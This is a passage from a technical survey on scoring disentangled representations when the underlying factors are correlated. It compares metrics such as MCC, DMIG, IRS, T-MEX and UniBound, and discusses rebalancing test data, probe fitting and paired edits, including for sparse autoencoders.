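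A simple way to reduce the inflation is to choose the pairs on one half of the data and compute their correlations on the other. Khemakhem and colleagues did this on image datasets, and *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) did something similar with strongly correlated factors. For 4,096 codes and 400 samples, splitting the data lowers the chance level from about 0.20 to 0.06. The remainder comes from taking absolute values, and it averages to zero if the sign of each correlation is also taken from the first half.

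R² was close to 0 for random codes in all the experiments, but only because the evaluation used separate test data. If the regression is fitted and scored on the same n samples, m random codes explain on average m/(n − 1) of a factor's variance. With 100 codes and 200 samples, the average R² is 0.50.

Small samples also make some scores unstable. MCC became stable by about 100 samples in most settings, while DCI disentanglement needed at least 500. With nonlinear codes, R² also needed at least 500, and its standard deviation across seeds was about 0.35 with 50 samples. MIG returned no value with 50 samples. A stable score can still be wrong, and more data does not reduce the effect of correlation on MCC.

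### Which score has which property

*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposed T-MEX, a score based on tests of conditional independence, for factors that influence one another. Joshi and colleagues summarise their own results below.

| Score | Unaffected by correlation | Detects lost factors, allows for redundant ones | Unaffected by extra codes | Near 0 for random codes |
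|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC (Pearson or Spearman) | No | No | No | No |
| R² | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| DCI disentanglement | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| MIG | No | No | No | Partly |
| T-MEX | Partly | No | No | Partly |

They recommend R² for correlated factors. This is sound advice for testing whether an encoder has preserved the factors up to a linear mixing, and the "Yes" in the first column applies only to encoders that have. But R² does not show whether the factors are separate, which is what most people use MCC to find out. The table also counts failures without weighting them by severity. Splitting the data largely removes MCC's problem with random codes, and counting unmatched factors as zero removes part of its problem with lost factors, but neither change affects the inflation from correlation.

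### Scoring known encoders before the real one

Constructed encoders are also useful for evaluating a particular model, and researchers who study sparse autoencoders have begun to test their scores with them. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features, trained 35 sparse autoencoders on them, and built another that returned the true values of the 4,096 most frequent features. On one widely used score, which tests whether removing features can correct a biased probe, 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders ranked above the constructed one.

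Testing a score on random or partly random models can also show how little it depends on training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders with some of their random initial weights frozen came within 3–8% of fully trained ones when a probe could use five features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem for scores that measure how well a written explanation predicts when a feature is active.

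Joshi and colleagues advise reporting every score for a random encoder with the same numbers of codes, factors and samples. On correlated factors, an evaluator also needs a perfect and a mixed encoder for comparison. The procedure takes a few lines of code:

1. Take the factor values of the actual test set, so that the known encoders face the same correlations and the same sample size as the real one.
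2. Build a perfect encoder by copying each factor into its own code. If the real encoder has more codes, fill the rest with noise. Make a second version with enough noise in every code to match the real encoder's R².
3. Build mixed encoders by adding half of a correlated factor to each code, and by subtracting half. If R² is among the scores, also build one that merges two correlated factors into their sum.
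4. Build a random encoder by shuffling the real encoder's codes across observations, keeping the codes of each observation together. This preserves their distribution and their correlations with each other but breaks their link to the factors.
5. Score all of these with the same program, probe and data split as the real encoder, over several random seeds, and report the results next to the real score.

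Suppose a trained encoder of two factors that correlate at 0.8 gets an MCC of 0.97 and an R² of 0.99 on 1,000 samples. The shuffled codes get about 0.03 and 0, so chance doesn't explain the trained encoder's scores. The merged encoder gets 0.95 and 0.90, so the trained encoder's higher R² makes a complete merger unlikely. But the encoder that adds half of the other factor to each code gets 0.98 and 1, slightly higher than the trained encoder on both. The evaluator can therefore report that the trained encoder preserves both factors, but not yet that it separates them. If the factors were independent, the same mixed encoder would get an MCC of 0.89, and a score of 0.97 would rule out mixing of that strength.

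## Using scores corrected for dependence

A code can carry information about more than one factor because the factors are correlated or because the encoder mixes them. Several newer scores try to separate these two sources.

### Dividing MIG by its ceiling

The simplest correction changes only the denominator of MIG. Watcharasupat and Lerch (2021), in *Evaluation of Latent Space Disentanglement in the Presence of Interdependent Attributes*, propose dependency-aware MIG (DMIG) for models trained so that code i follows factor i:

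DMIG(zᵢ) = [I(ẑᵢ; zᵢ) − I(ẑⱼ; zᵢ)] / H(zᵢ | zⱼ).

Here ẑⱼ is the other code most informative about zᵢ, and zⱼ is the factor assigned to ẑⱼ. If ẑⱼ has no assigned factor, the denominator is H(zᵢ), as in ordinary MIG. The new denominator equals the gap that a perfect encoder would have. For the two binary factors that agree nine times in ten, the gap and the denominator are both 0.469 bits, so the encoder that copies A and B scores 1.

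The fixed assignment of codes to factors changes how encoders rank within one dataset, which division alone would not do. Consider the encoder that copies A and leaves code 2 constant. DMIG assigns B to code 2, but code 1 is more informative about B, so the gap for B is negative. A scores 2.13 and B scores −1.13, for an average of 0.5.

Watcharasupat and Lerch tested DMIG on NSynth, a dataset of four-second recordings of single musical notes. They trained a variational autoencoder with 512 codes and tied one code to a note's brightness and another to its depth, two strongly correlated properties. Each property's rank correlation with its code showed that training had worked, yet MIG stayed around 0.01. DMIG was much higher and increased along with MIG, but it also went well above 1.

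They attribute this partly to the entropy of continuous variables, which can be negative. For two standard normal factors, H(zᵢ | zⱼ) is 0.85 bits at a correlation of 0.9, about zero at 0.97 and −0.78 at 0.99. The entropy also depends on the unit of measurement, since multiplying a factor by 100 adds 6.6 bits. Sorting the factors into bins avoids negative entropies, but as the example with 2.13 shows, a single factor can still score above 1. Evaluators should therefore check each factor's score before averaging.

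Very strong correlation makes the score unstable. If A and B agree 99% of the time, the denominator falls to 0.081 bits, and an error of 0.02 bits in the estimated gap changes the score by 0.25. At 90% agreement, the same error changes the score by 0.04.

DMIG also accounts for only one other code at a time, so it cannot detect when two other codes jointly determine a factor. It corrects the maximum score only for perfect encoders. If each code flips at random in 5% of cases, DMIG is 0.71 for independent factors and 0.63 for the correlated ones. With 10% flips, it is 0.45 for the correlated factors, below the 0.5 it gives an encoder that records A and whether A and B agree.

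### Minimality and sufficiency

Almudévar and Ortega start from a definition instead of an existing score. A code ẑⱼ that represents factor zᵢ should meet four conditions:

- **Factors-invariance:** given zᵢ, the code reveals nothing more about the other factors.
- **Nuisances-invariance:** given zᵢ, the code reveals nothing about properties outside the list of factors, such as shadows in a photograph of fruit.
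- **Representations-invariance:** given ẑⱼ, the other codes reveal nothing more about zᵢ.
- **Explicitness:** all the codes together reveal as much about zᵢ as the observation does.

Two properties summarise these conditions. A code is minimal if everything it reveals about the observation is information about its factor, and sufficient if it reveals everything about its factor that the observation does.

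Their theorem on sufficiency follows from the fact that processing an observation cannot add information:

I(ẑⱼ; zᵢ) ≤ I(ẑ; zᵢ) ≤ I(x; zᵢ).

Sufficiency means the two ends are equal, so both inequalities must be equalities. Equality on the left is representations-invariance and equality on the right is explicitness, so sufficiency is equivalent to the two conditions together.

A similar argument shows that a minimal code meets both of the other conditions, but a code can meet them without being minimal. Suppose size, colour and background are independent coin flips, and a code records an object's size and whether its colour matches the background. Given size, the code gives no information about colour alone or background alone, so it meets all four conditions for size. But it isn't minimal, because it also contains whether colour and background match. Almudévar and Ortega therefore claim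 too much when they state that the four conditions hold if and only if a representation is minimal and sufficient.

The two scores are

minimality of code j = maxᵢ I(ẑⱼ; zᵢ) / I(ẑⱼ; x),

sufficiency for factor i = maxⱼ I(ẑⱼ; zᵢ) / I(x; zᵢ),

averaged over codes and factors respectively. To estimate them, Almudévar and Ortega sort continuous values into bins and replace the denominators with the entropies H(ẑⱼ) and H(zᵢ). This requires only factor labels, and the copying encoder scores 1 on both at any correlation.

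Noise lowers both scores, but the amount doesn't depend on the correlation. With 5% flips, both are 0.71 whether A and B are independent or agree nine times in ten. How to interpret minimality depends on where the noise comes from, because replacing I(ẑⱼ; x) with H(ẑⱼ) assumes that the observation fully determines the code. If glare in the photographs causes the flips, the code contains information about something other than A, and 0.71 is correct. If the encoder is random, the flips contain no information about the photograph, and the true minimality is 1. Encoding the same photograph several times would distinguish the two cases.

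### How Almudévar and Ortega tested their scores

In their main constructed test, Almudévar and Ortega used 5,000 samples, 20 bins and four factors with five classes each. Each factor was a weighted average of four random numbers, sorted into classes, and changing the weights made the factors more or less dependent. Each code was a weighted average of the factors, passed through a cosine. They expected a good score to be 1 for separate codes at any level of dependence, and to rise for mixed codes as the factors became more dependent. Only minimality and sufficiency met both expectations.

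The second expectation is debatable. Almudévar and Ortega reason that when shape and colour are almost perfectly correlated, a code that mixes them contains little besides information about shape. But the encoder still responds to both factors, so under the functional definition its score should not improve. Joshi and colleagues likewise require that a score stay constant when only the correlation changes.

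If both codes record A and B in full, for example as A + 0.5B and 0.5A + B with the factors coded as 0 and 1, sufficiency is 1 at any correlation. Minimality is 0.50 when the factors are independent, 0.68 when they agree 90% of the time and 0.93 when they agree 99% of the time. At 99% agreement, this mixed encoder scores higher on both measures than the separate encoder with 5% flips.

In the test's most dependent setting, all four factors are identical because each becomes the same equally weighted average. Mixing four copies of one factor changes nothing, so a score of 1 in this setting is not evidence that the method can recognise an encoder that keeps strongly correlated factors separate.

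Another test added random nuisance of up to 0.8 units to each code, with the classes one unit apart. Minimality fell, while sufficiency and the existing scores did not change. Minimality could not have fallen much below 0.54, because each code still determined its factor (2.32 bits) and 20 bins can hold at most 4.32 bits. Almudévar and Ortega found that using more bins lowered minimality further, so any reported value should include the number of bins.

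They also trained 36 encoders on each of three image datasets, combining six architectures with six training methods. They scored each encoder on data with one, two or three correlated pairs of factors, or with one factor that depended on all the others. Sufficiency consistently tracked how accurately a classifier with 1,000 training samples could predict a factor from a single code. This is reassuring but unsurprising, because sufficiency itself measures how much the best single code reveals. Minimality consistently tracked interventional robustness, a score based on a different idea.

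### Calculating the effect of an intervention

Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018) ask in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* how much a code would change if its factor were held fixed while the others were changed. They allow factors to correlate through common causes, but not to cause one another. For example, a 3D printer that can make certain shapes only in certain colours creates a correlation between shape and colour, but repainting an object does not change its shape.

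Their interventional robustness score (IRS) takes four steps for code j and factor i:

1. Fix the factor at one value and calculate the average code, weighting the other factors as they occur in the whole dataset.
2. Set the other factors to each combination in turn, and record the largest shift from that average.
3. Repeat for every value of the fixed factor and average the largest shifts.
4. Divide by the largest shift from the overall average when every factor can change, and subtract the result from 1.

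The weighting in step 1 corrects for correlation. If A = 1, then B = 1 in 90% of cases, so the code A + 0.5B has an ordinary average of 1.45. The weighting instead uses B's frequency across the whole dataset, where B is 1 half the time, so the average becomes 1.25. Setting B to 0 or 1 shifts the code by 0.25 from this average. With nothing fixed, the largest shift is 0.75, so the IRS is 1 − 0.25/0.75 = 0.67. The IRS is the same when the factors are independent, whereas this encoder's MCC rises from 0.89 with independent factors to 0.98 with correlated ones.

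Correlation can still affect the score through its denominator. For example, a code that is 1 when A and B agree and 0 otherwise has an IRS of 0 if A and B are independent, but 0.44 if they agree 90% of the time. The code's overall average rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which increases the largest possible shift, the denominator, while the numerator stays the same.

Suter and colleagues applied IRS to five kinds of variational autoencoder, each with ten codes. The model that ranked first on DCI disentanglement (0.39) ranked fourth on IRS (0.43), while the model that ranked last on DCI disentanglement (0.16) ranked first on IRS (0.72). Suter and colleagues traced one discrepancy between the metrics to a code that varied almost linearly with an object's size but also varied considerably with its position and orientation. This code ranked in the top 18% of codes on DCI's importance measure and in the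 bottom 4% on IRS.

The images contained every combination of factors exactly once, so this experiment did not test the correction for correlation. Averaging makes IRS insensitive to random flips in large samples. But IRS also uses the largest shift, so a few noisy codes from a rare combination can determine the result.

A related approach, from *Enriching Disentanglement* (Zhang and Sugiyama, 2023), computes the score directly from the functional definition. It holds a code's own factor fixed, varies the other factors over all their values and measures how much the code varies, for example by its variance. Every combination of factor values counts equally, so correlation cannot affect the result. On ten constructed encoders, all five versions of the paper's modularity score were perfect for all the modular encoders and no others. The paper leaves to future work cases where only some combinations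 are available.

### Testing one dependence at a time

T-MEX, the score that Yao and colleagues propose, replaces the size of an effect with a yes-or-no test. The evaluator first writes down a table V of intended dependences, with a 1 where a code should depend on a factor and a 0 elsewhere. For every code and factor, a statistical test then checks whether the two are independent given all the other factors. If the test rejects independence, the corresponding entry in a second table, W, is 1. The score is the number of entries on which the tables differ:

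T-MEX = Σᵢⱼ 1(Vᵢⱼ ≠ Wᵢⱼ).

Lower scores are better. V can come from an identifiability theorem. If the theorem allows two factors to mix within a block, the evaluator can mark both dependences as intended.

In the binary example, code 1 of the copying encoder predicts B 90% of the time. But among objects with the same A, code 1 is constant, so it carries no information about B. With enough data, T-MEX gives this encoder about 0 errors. Random flips don't change this result, because they are equally common whatever the value of B.

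Even a perfect encoder can produce errors by chance. At the usual 5% significance level, each 0 in V adds up to 0.05 errors on average. With ten codes and ten factors, V has 90 zeros, which add up to 4.5 errors on average. Yao and colleagues recommend correcting for multiple tests when all the tests use the same sample.

Their simulation had five causally related variables, three of them hidden behind a nonlinear generator. One code was supposed to depend only on the first hidden variable. They compared three versions of it on 50 datasets of 4,096 observations:

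| Code | T-MEX | R² for variable 1 | R² for variable 2 | R² for variable 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Barely trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Fully trained, with variables 2 and 3 mixed in | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

R² for variables 2 and 3 is lower in the last row than in the first, although only the code in the last row was built to depend on them. T-MEX correctly found both of that code's unwanted dependences in every dataset. It also ranks the code below the barely trained one, which represents variable 1 much worse. T-MEX counts dependences but doesn't measure their size, so with thousands of observations even slight mixing counts as a full error.

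Yao and colleagues also used T-MEX on videos of ants from a randomised experiment on whether exposure to a pathogen changes grooming. They trained 2,400 classifiers to detect grooming and tested whether predictions depended on exposure once the true behaviour was known. Among classifiers with over 80% accuracy, those that failed the test gave more biased estimates of the effect of exposure (p = 0.0047). The p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the classifiers share videos and image features and so are not independent observations. Still, the test checks whether a classifier makes different errors in the treated and untreated groups, which accuracy does not measure.

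Noise in the labels is more harmful than noise in the codes. Suppose code 1 copies A perfectly but 5% of the labels for A are wrong. Among objects labelled large, code 1 is 1 for 99.4% of the red ones and 67.9% of the others, because a label that conflicts with the colour is more often a mistake. A perfect code would therefore appear to depend on colour. Missing factors cause a similar problem. If a code for foot length also responds to age, and nobody recorded age, the code may appear to depend on height instead.

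### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition divides the information that two sources provide about a target into three kinds. Unique information comes from only one source, redundant information is available from either, and synergistic information requires both. *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition* (Tokui and Sato, 2021) uses a factor as the target, one code as the first source, and all the remaining codes as the second.

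Ordinary mutual information gives three equations for these four amounts, so a further definition is needed to fix them. Researchers have not agreed on one. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) reviews the competing measures, and *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) adds to the known problems with the framework. Tokui and Sato avoid the dispute by calculating upper and lower bounds that hold under any definition with non-negative amounts. They turn the lower bound on unique information into a score:

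UniBound = (1/K) Σₖ maxⱼ max(0, I(ẑⱼ; zₖ) − I(ẑ₋ⱼ; zₖ)) / H(zₖ),

where ẑ₋ⱼ stands for all codes except j.

UniBound detects duplication that MIG misses. In one calculation, Tokui and Sato took five codes that represented five independent normal factors with a little noise, and added five more codes containing a rotated copy. As the copy became more precise, MIG fell only from 1.63 to 1.47, because no single added code revealed much, while UniBound fell from 1.63 to 0. (Both start above 1 because the factors are continuous.) In trained models, UniBound also gave low scores to FactorVAE, a method that scored well on MIG but stored the same information in several codes.

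None of their tests used correlated factors, and UniBound does not correct for correlation. With two codes, the copying encoder scores 0.47 on both UniBound and MIG. If one factor correlates with several others, the encoder scores lower on UniBound than on MIG, because the other codes jointly predict that factor better than any one of them does.

The full decomposition is more useful than the score. For the copying encoder, the upper and lower bounds coincide. Of the one bit about A, 0.47 bits are unique to code 1, none are synergistic, and 0.53 are redundant, which is exactly the information that the factors share. For the encoder that records A and whether A and B agree, 0.47 of the one bit about B is synergistic, because knowing whether they agree gives no information about B without also knowing A. An evaluator can therefore compare the decomposition with that of a perfect encoder on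 the same data. Noise makes this comparison less clear. With 5% flips in the copying encoder, for example, the synergistic part could be anywhere from 0 to 0.09 bits.

### Comparing the corrected scores

The table gives each score for two binary factors that agree 90% of the time, assuming unlimited data and correct labels. T-MEX counts errors other than false alarms, so lower is better.

| Encoder | DMIG | Minimality | Sufficiency | IRS | T-MEX | UniBound |
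|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Copies A and B, 5% flips | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| A, and whether A and B agree | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.77 |
| A + 0.5B and 0.5A + B | 0 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 | 0 |
| Copies A, ignores B | 0.50 | 1 (code 1 only) | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |

Only T-MEX gives a perfect score to both encoders that are separate and complete, and a worse score to every other encoder. IRS identifies the mixed encoders and measures how strongly they mix, but it gives a constant code no weight in its average, so it cannot detect that B is missing. T-MEX and IRS work well together, with R² as a check for lost information.

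| Score | Data needed | Tolerance of correlation | Treatment of functional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMIG | Factor labels and an assigned code for each factor | Good for exact codes; falls with noise; unstable when correlation is very strong | Undefined if one factor determines another; misses dependences on several factors |
| Minimality and sufficiency | Factor labels; codes fixed by the observation | Good for separate codes; too high for some mixed ones | Redundant factors count as preserved if one code determines them |
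| IRS | Labels for all factors; no factor causes another; all relevant combinations | Good, apart from changes in the denominator | Mixed codes can pass because the revealing combinations are missing |
| T-MEX | Accurate labels for all factors, a table of intended dependences and a suitable test | Good, but needs more data as correlation rises | Perfect encoders fail |
| UniBound | Factor labels and the joint distribution of the codes | Poor without a perfect encoder for comparison | Counts information available from the other codes as redundant |

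### Factors that never come apart

Conditioning on A means comparing cases with the same A but different values of B. These cases become rarer as the correlation ρ between A and B strengthens. For a linear test of a weak effect, only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance in B is usable, so the required sample grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²).

| A and B agree | Correlation | Cases per 1,000 where they differ | Sample needed, relative to independent factors |
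|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 500 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 100 | 2.8 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 10 | 25 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 1 | 250 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | No sample is large enough |

In the last row, B is constant once A is fixed. Everything is independent of a constant, so every code passes the test for factors-invariance, even if it would respond to a change in B alone. Every code that varies also passes under IRS, because the IRS algorithm only tries combinations that occur in the data. With T-MEX, the same dependence between A and B worsens the copying encoder's score, because no test can detect that code 1 depends on A once B is fixed. The encoder therefore gets two errors, as many as an encoder with two constant codes.

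This can happen even when no two factors are correlated. Let A and B be independent coin flips and let C record whether they match. Any two determine the third. A perfect encoder of all three has a MIG of 1 and a DMIG of 1, but its UniBound is 0 and T-MEX counts three errors. Checking how well all the other factors together predict each one would reveal the problem before scoring.

When A and B always agree, no formula can distinguish an encoder that copies A from one that copies B, because both give the same codes for every observation. The functional definition distinguishes them by what happens when A changes and B does not, but the data contain no such case. The evaluator can either treat A and B as one factor or find observations in which they differ.

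## Choosing test data in which the factors vary separately

A trained encoder is a fixed function that an evaluator can run on any observations. The evaluator can therefore compute an ordinary score on data in which A and B vary separately, rather than correct the score for their correlation. On this data, the MIG of the encoder that ignores B drops from 0.77 to 0.50, which correctly places it below both the exact and the noisy copies of A and B, but the difficulty with this approach is finding or making the data.

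### Held-out data with the same correlation

Evaluators usually test on a random part of the original data that they set aside before training. This test set has the same correlation as the training data, so it shows how well an encoder and a probe will work if the data distribution stays the same, but it can hide errors on rare combinations of factor values. In the running example, a classifier that reports B as its guess for A is right 90% of the time but wrong about every object for which the two differ.

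Waterbirds, a standard dataset for this problem, consists of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In 95% of its training images, the bird appears in its usual surroundings. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network to tell landbirds from waterbirds. Its average accuracy was 98.1% when the four combinations of bird and background were weighted by their frequency in the training data, but its accuracy on the worst combination was 74.9%. Reporting accuracy for each combination separately reveals such a gap without new data, provided the rare combinations have enough examples.

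### The cost of rebalancing

To make all four combinations count equally, the evaluator gives each observation a weight equal to the desired share of its combination divided by the actual share. At 90% agreement, the common combinations get a weight of 0.25/0.45 = 0.56 and the rare ones 0.25/0.05 = 5. The result then depends heavily on a few observations. The effective sample size measures the loss:

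n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

With 1,000 observations, 900 have a weight of 0.56 and 100 have a weight of 5. Dividing the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares gives 1,000²/2,778 = 360, so a weighted average is about as precise as a plain average over 360 balanced observations, if results vary equally within each combination. For two balanced binary factors with correlation ρ, the effective sample size is always 1 − ρ² of the actual one, the same share as in tests that hold A fixed.

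The alternative is to keep every example of the rarest combination and discard examples of the others until all are equally common. This works with any scoring program but wastes more data.

| A and B agree | Weight of a rare case relative to a common one | Effective sample per 1,000, reweighted | Sample per 1,000 after discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 9 | 360 | 200 |
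| 99% | 99 | 40 | 20 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 4 | 2 |
| 100% | Undefined | None | None |

Real datasets are often less favourable because the factors are unbalanced. In the Waterbirds training data, the four combinations of bird type and background have 3,498, 184, 56 and 1,057 images. Weighting them equally gives an effective sample of 652 out of 4,795, and discarding images until the combinations are equal in size leaves 224. But the factors can be independent without the four combinations being equally common. If the evaluator uses weights that remove only the dependence and keep the original shares of each bird type and each background, the effective sample is about 1,190.

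Rebalancing also magnifies labelling errors. Suppose 1% of the labels for A are wrong and A and B agree 99% of the time. Half the apparent disagreements are then labelling errors, and rebalancing gives the disagreements half the weight. A code that copies A perfectly would match the label for A in 99% of the original cases but only 75% of the reweighted ones. The labels of the rare cases are therefore worth checking by hand before reweighting.

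Reweighting can fail when the factors are continuous. If two factors are normally distributed and correlate at 0.5 or more, the weights that would make them independent have infinite variance, so a few extreme observations can dominate a sample of any size. The Nigerian children's height and foot length correlate at 0.652, so they have this problem if they are normally distributed. An evaluator could restrict the test to a range in which all combinations of the factors are reasonably common, or cap the weights and accept some remaining correlation.

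Even when rebalancing succeeds, it removes only the dependence between factors the evaluator has listed. If red objects also tend to appear outdoors and nobody recorded the setting, colour and setting remain correlated.

### Combinations that never occur

Reweighting the data cannot make up for a combination of factors that has no examples. Such gaps are common even in very large datasets. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) counted noun-adjective pairs in LAION-400M, a web-scale dataset of captioned images, and found that most pairs never occurred. Plausible descriptions such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were rare or absent.

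If the existing data lack some combinations of factors, the evaluator has to collect or make new examples. A simulator can render any combination, and pasting objects onto new backgrounds takes less work than taking new photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues made a version of Waterbirds in which the training data had no birds in unusual surroundings. A network trained on it was 38.4% accurate on the worst combination. On birds against a plain grey background, its worst accuracy was 94%, so it had learned to recognise the birds but relied on the background when there was one.

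### Training, fitting and scoring

An evaluation with a probe uses one dataset to train the encoder, another to fit the probe, and a third to compute the score. The factors can be correlated differently in each. MIG and MCC need no probe, so balancing the scoring data is enough for them. DCI, R² and classification accuracy also depend on the data used to fit the probe.

Suppose code 1 copies binary factor A but has the wrong value in 20% of cases, while code 2 copies binary factor B and has the wrong value in only 5%. The encoder is disentangled because each code depends on one factor. On data where A and B agree 90% of the time, code 2 matches A in 86% of cases and code 1 matches it in only 80%. The most accurate probe for A therefore predicts the value of code 2 whenever the codes differ.

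| Data used to fit the probe for A | Accuracy on correlated data | Accuracy on balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 86% | 50% |
| Balanced | 80% | 80% |

The accuracy of the probe from the first row falls to chance when the correlation disappears, so the encoder appears to have confused A with B. An encoder that had lost A entirely and kept only code 2 would get the same 86% and 50%. Fitting the probe on balanced data distinguishes the two encoders, because the one that lost A would then score 50%.

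Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that even without noise, when the right codes predict a label perfectly, a linear probe can still use the wrong ones. They assume that the probe separates the two classes by the widest possible margin, which logistic regression approaches after long training on separable data. The probe uses the wrong codes if they also predict the label for the examples closest to the boundary.

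For example, let code 1 record size from −3 to 3, with positive values counting as large, and let code 2 be 1 for red objects and −1 for others. In the probe's sample, the borderline objects follow the usual pattern, with red objects at size 1 and non-red objects at size −1. The few exceptions, non-red objects of size 3 and red objects of size −3, are far from the boundary. A probe that uses only code 1 has a margin of 1. Weighting both codes equally widens the margin to 1.41, so the probe does that and would misclassify a blue object of size 0.5 as small. Adding borderline exceptions, such as a blue object of size 1 and a red one of size −1, reduces the weight on code 2 to zero.

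Kirichenko and colleagues showed how much the probe can matter by leaving the Waterbirds encoder unchanged and refitting only the network's last layer on balanced data. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy, weighted by each combination's share of the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Most of the original failure was therefore in the last layer. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that the advantage of group DRO, a training method that gives extra weight to groups with high error, also came largely from a better last layer and not from better features.

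These results show that the encoders kept the information about the factors, but not that they stored each factor in separate codes. A balanced probe that reads all the codes would also succeed if the codes stored the sum and difference of two factors. Funke and colleagues evaluate models trained on correlated data on data with different correlations. Their test is stricter because each probe reads only the codes assigned to its own factor.

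Test data may contain values that are new to the probe, the encoder or both, and *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (2020) distinguishes these cases. If the encoder was trained on red and blue objects but the probe only on red ones, blue objects are new to the probe alone, while green objects are new to both. If the probe then works for blue objects but not for green ones, this suggests that the encoder is responsible for the failure.

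### Unseen combinations

A more demanding test leaves some combinations of factor values out of the fitting data and scores the probe only on the omitted combinations. It measures whether a rule learned from some combinations carries over to others, which matters when it is impossible to collect them all.

In the binary example, the evaluator could fit a linear regression on three of the four combinations and leave out large objects that are not red. With the copying encoder, the regression predicts both factors correctly for the missing combination. With the encoder that records A and whether A and B agree, the regression for B fits the first three combinations perfectly but predicts red for the fourth. The test therefore detects this kind of mixing but not linear mixing, since codes of A + 0.5B and 0.5A + B also pass.

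Uselis and colleagues applied this test to image classifiers trained from scratch. With three values per factor and two training combinations per value, accuracy was near 100% on familiar combinations. On new ones, it dropped by about 78% for the digits in a coloured version of the MNIST dataset, but by only 3% for orientation in a dataset of simple shapes. In a harder setting with one combination per value, accuracy still dropped by 60–80% with up to four times as many images of the same combinations. Adding combinations helped much more. These figures are optimistic, because the researchers picked each network's best training checkpoint by its test accuracy.

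A network can fail on unseen combinations of factors even when its encoder captures the information needed to classify them. When training covered between a quarter and three quarters of the combinations, the networks classified 60–80% of new cases correctly, but a linear probe fitted on all combinations recovered the factors almost perfectly from the same features. The features for new combinations were distinguishable, but they fell in regions where the original classifier mislabeled them.

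*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* fixes the encoder and withholds combinations only from the probe. Its linear probes were trained on 10% of all combinations. With pretrained encoders, they did better on unseen combinations when the representation was closer to a sum of one vector per factor. The encoders may have seen those combinations during pretraining, so this tests how well the probe transfers to new combinations. Accuracies on "unseen combinations" are seldom comparable across papers because the training sets are chosen differently. Some earlier work trains on a random 70% of combinations, and some requires only that every individual factor value appear in training.

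### Pairs that differ in one factor

The most direct test of the functional definition uses pairs of observations that differ in one factor. The evaluator changes A, keeps everything else fixed, and checks which codes change. The encoder that records A in one code and whether A and B agree in the other changes both codes in every such pair. The strength of the correlation in the original data does not matter, because every pair provides a comparison.

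Results from pairs of examples that differ in one factor hold only for the starting points and changes the evaluator tries. A code might respond to factor A only when an object is red, so the pairs should start from varied combinations of the other factors. The pairs also do not measure how often an error would matter in ordinary use.

Simulators can easily produce pairs of images that differ in only one factor, but such pairs are rare among photographs. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) uses an image-editing model to make two sets of them. In synCUB, the model changes one attribute of a bird, for example its breast from solid to spotted, guided by a photograph of another bird with the new attribute. In synCOCO, it removes every instance of one kind of object from an everyday scene. The final sets contain 2,933 pairs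 for synCUB and 2,534 for synCOCO.

Klotz and colleagues used the pairs to test sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. They first matched each annotated attribute to features on the original photographs, choosing up to three that together best predicted the label. An attribute counts as detected if any of its matched features is active. The score compares detection before and after the edit:

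TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem.

Δ_add is the average change in detection for the attribute that the edit adds, and Δ_rem is the same for the attribute it removes. Each change is 1 if the attribute is detected only after the edit, −1 if it is detected only before, and 0 otherwise. The maximum score is therefore 2 on synCUB, where one attribute replaces another, and 1 on synCOCO, which has no additions.

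The matching step uses ordinary photographs, so it can match a feature to the wrong concept when concepts are correlated. One feature matched to "sports ball" was most active on four tennis scenes, one of which contained no visible ball. If an edit removes the ball and leaves the court, a feature for tennis should stay active, so its score will be low.

TAPAScore was close to zero for untrained autoencoders and for random activations, as it should be. Trained autoencoders that matched attributes well on photographs did not always respond correctly to edits. The two scores were positively correlated on synCUB, but on synCOCO the correlation was near zero, or negative when each attribute had only one matched feature. For TopK autoencoders, a common type, matching on the bird photographs improved up to 2,048 features, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply.

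Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate numbers of features work best. This fits most of their CLIP results, but larger numbers hurt much less with DINOv2, and Matryoshka autoencoders kept improving up to 2,048 features on synCOCO. They also suspect that some large autoencoders overfitted the bird dataset, so the best number of features probably depends on the amount of training data.

### Edits that change too much

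An edit can alter more than the evaluator intended. If 10% of the edits to A also change B, a perfect code for B will change in 10% of the pairs, and the encoder will appear to mix the factors. Correlation makes this more likely, because an editing model trained on ordinary photographs may also change attributes that usually occur with the edited one.

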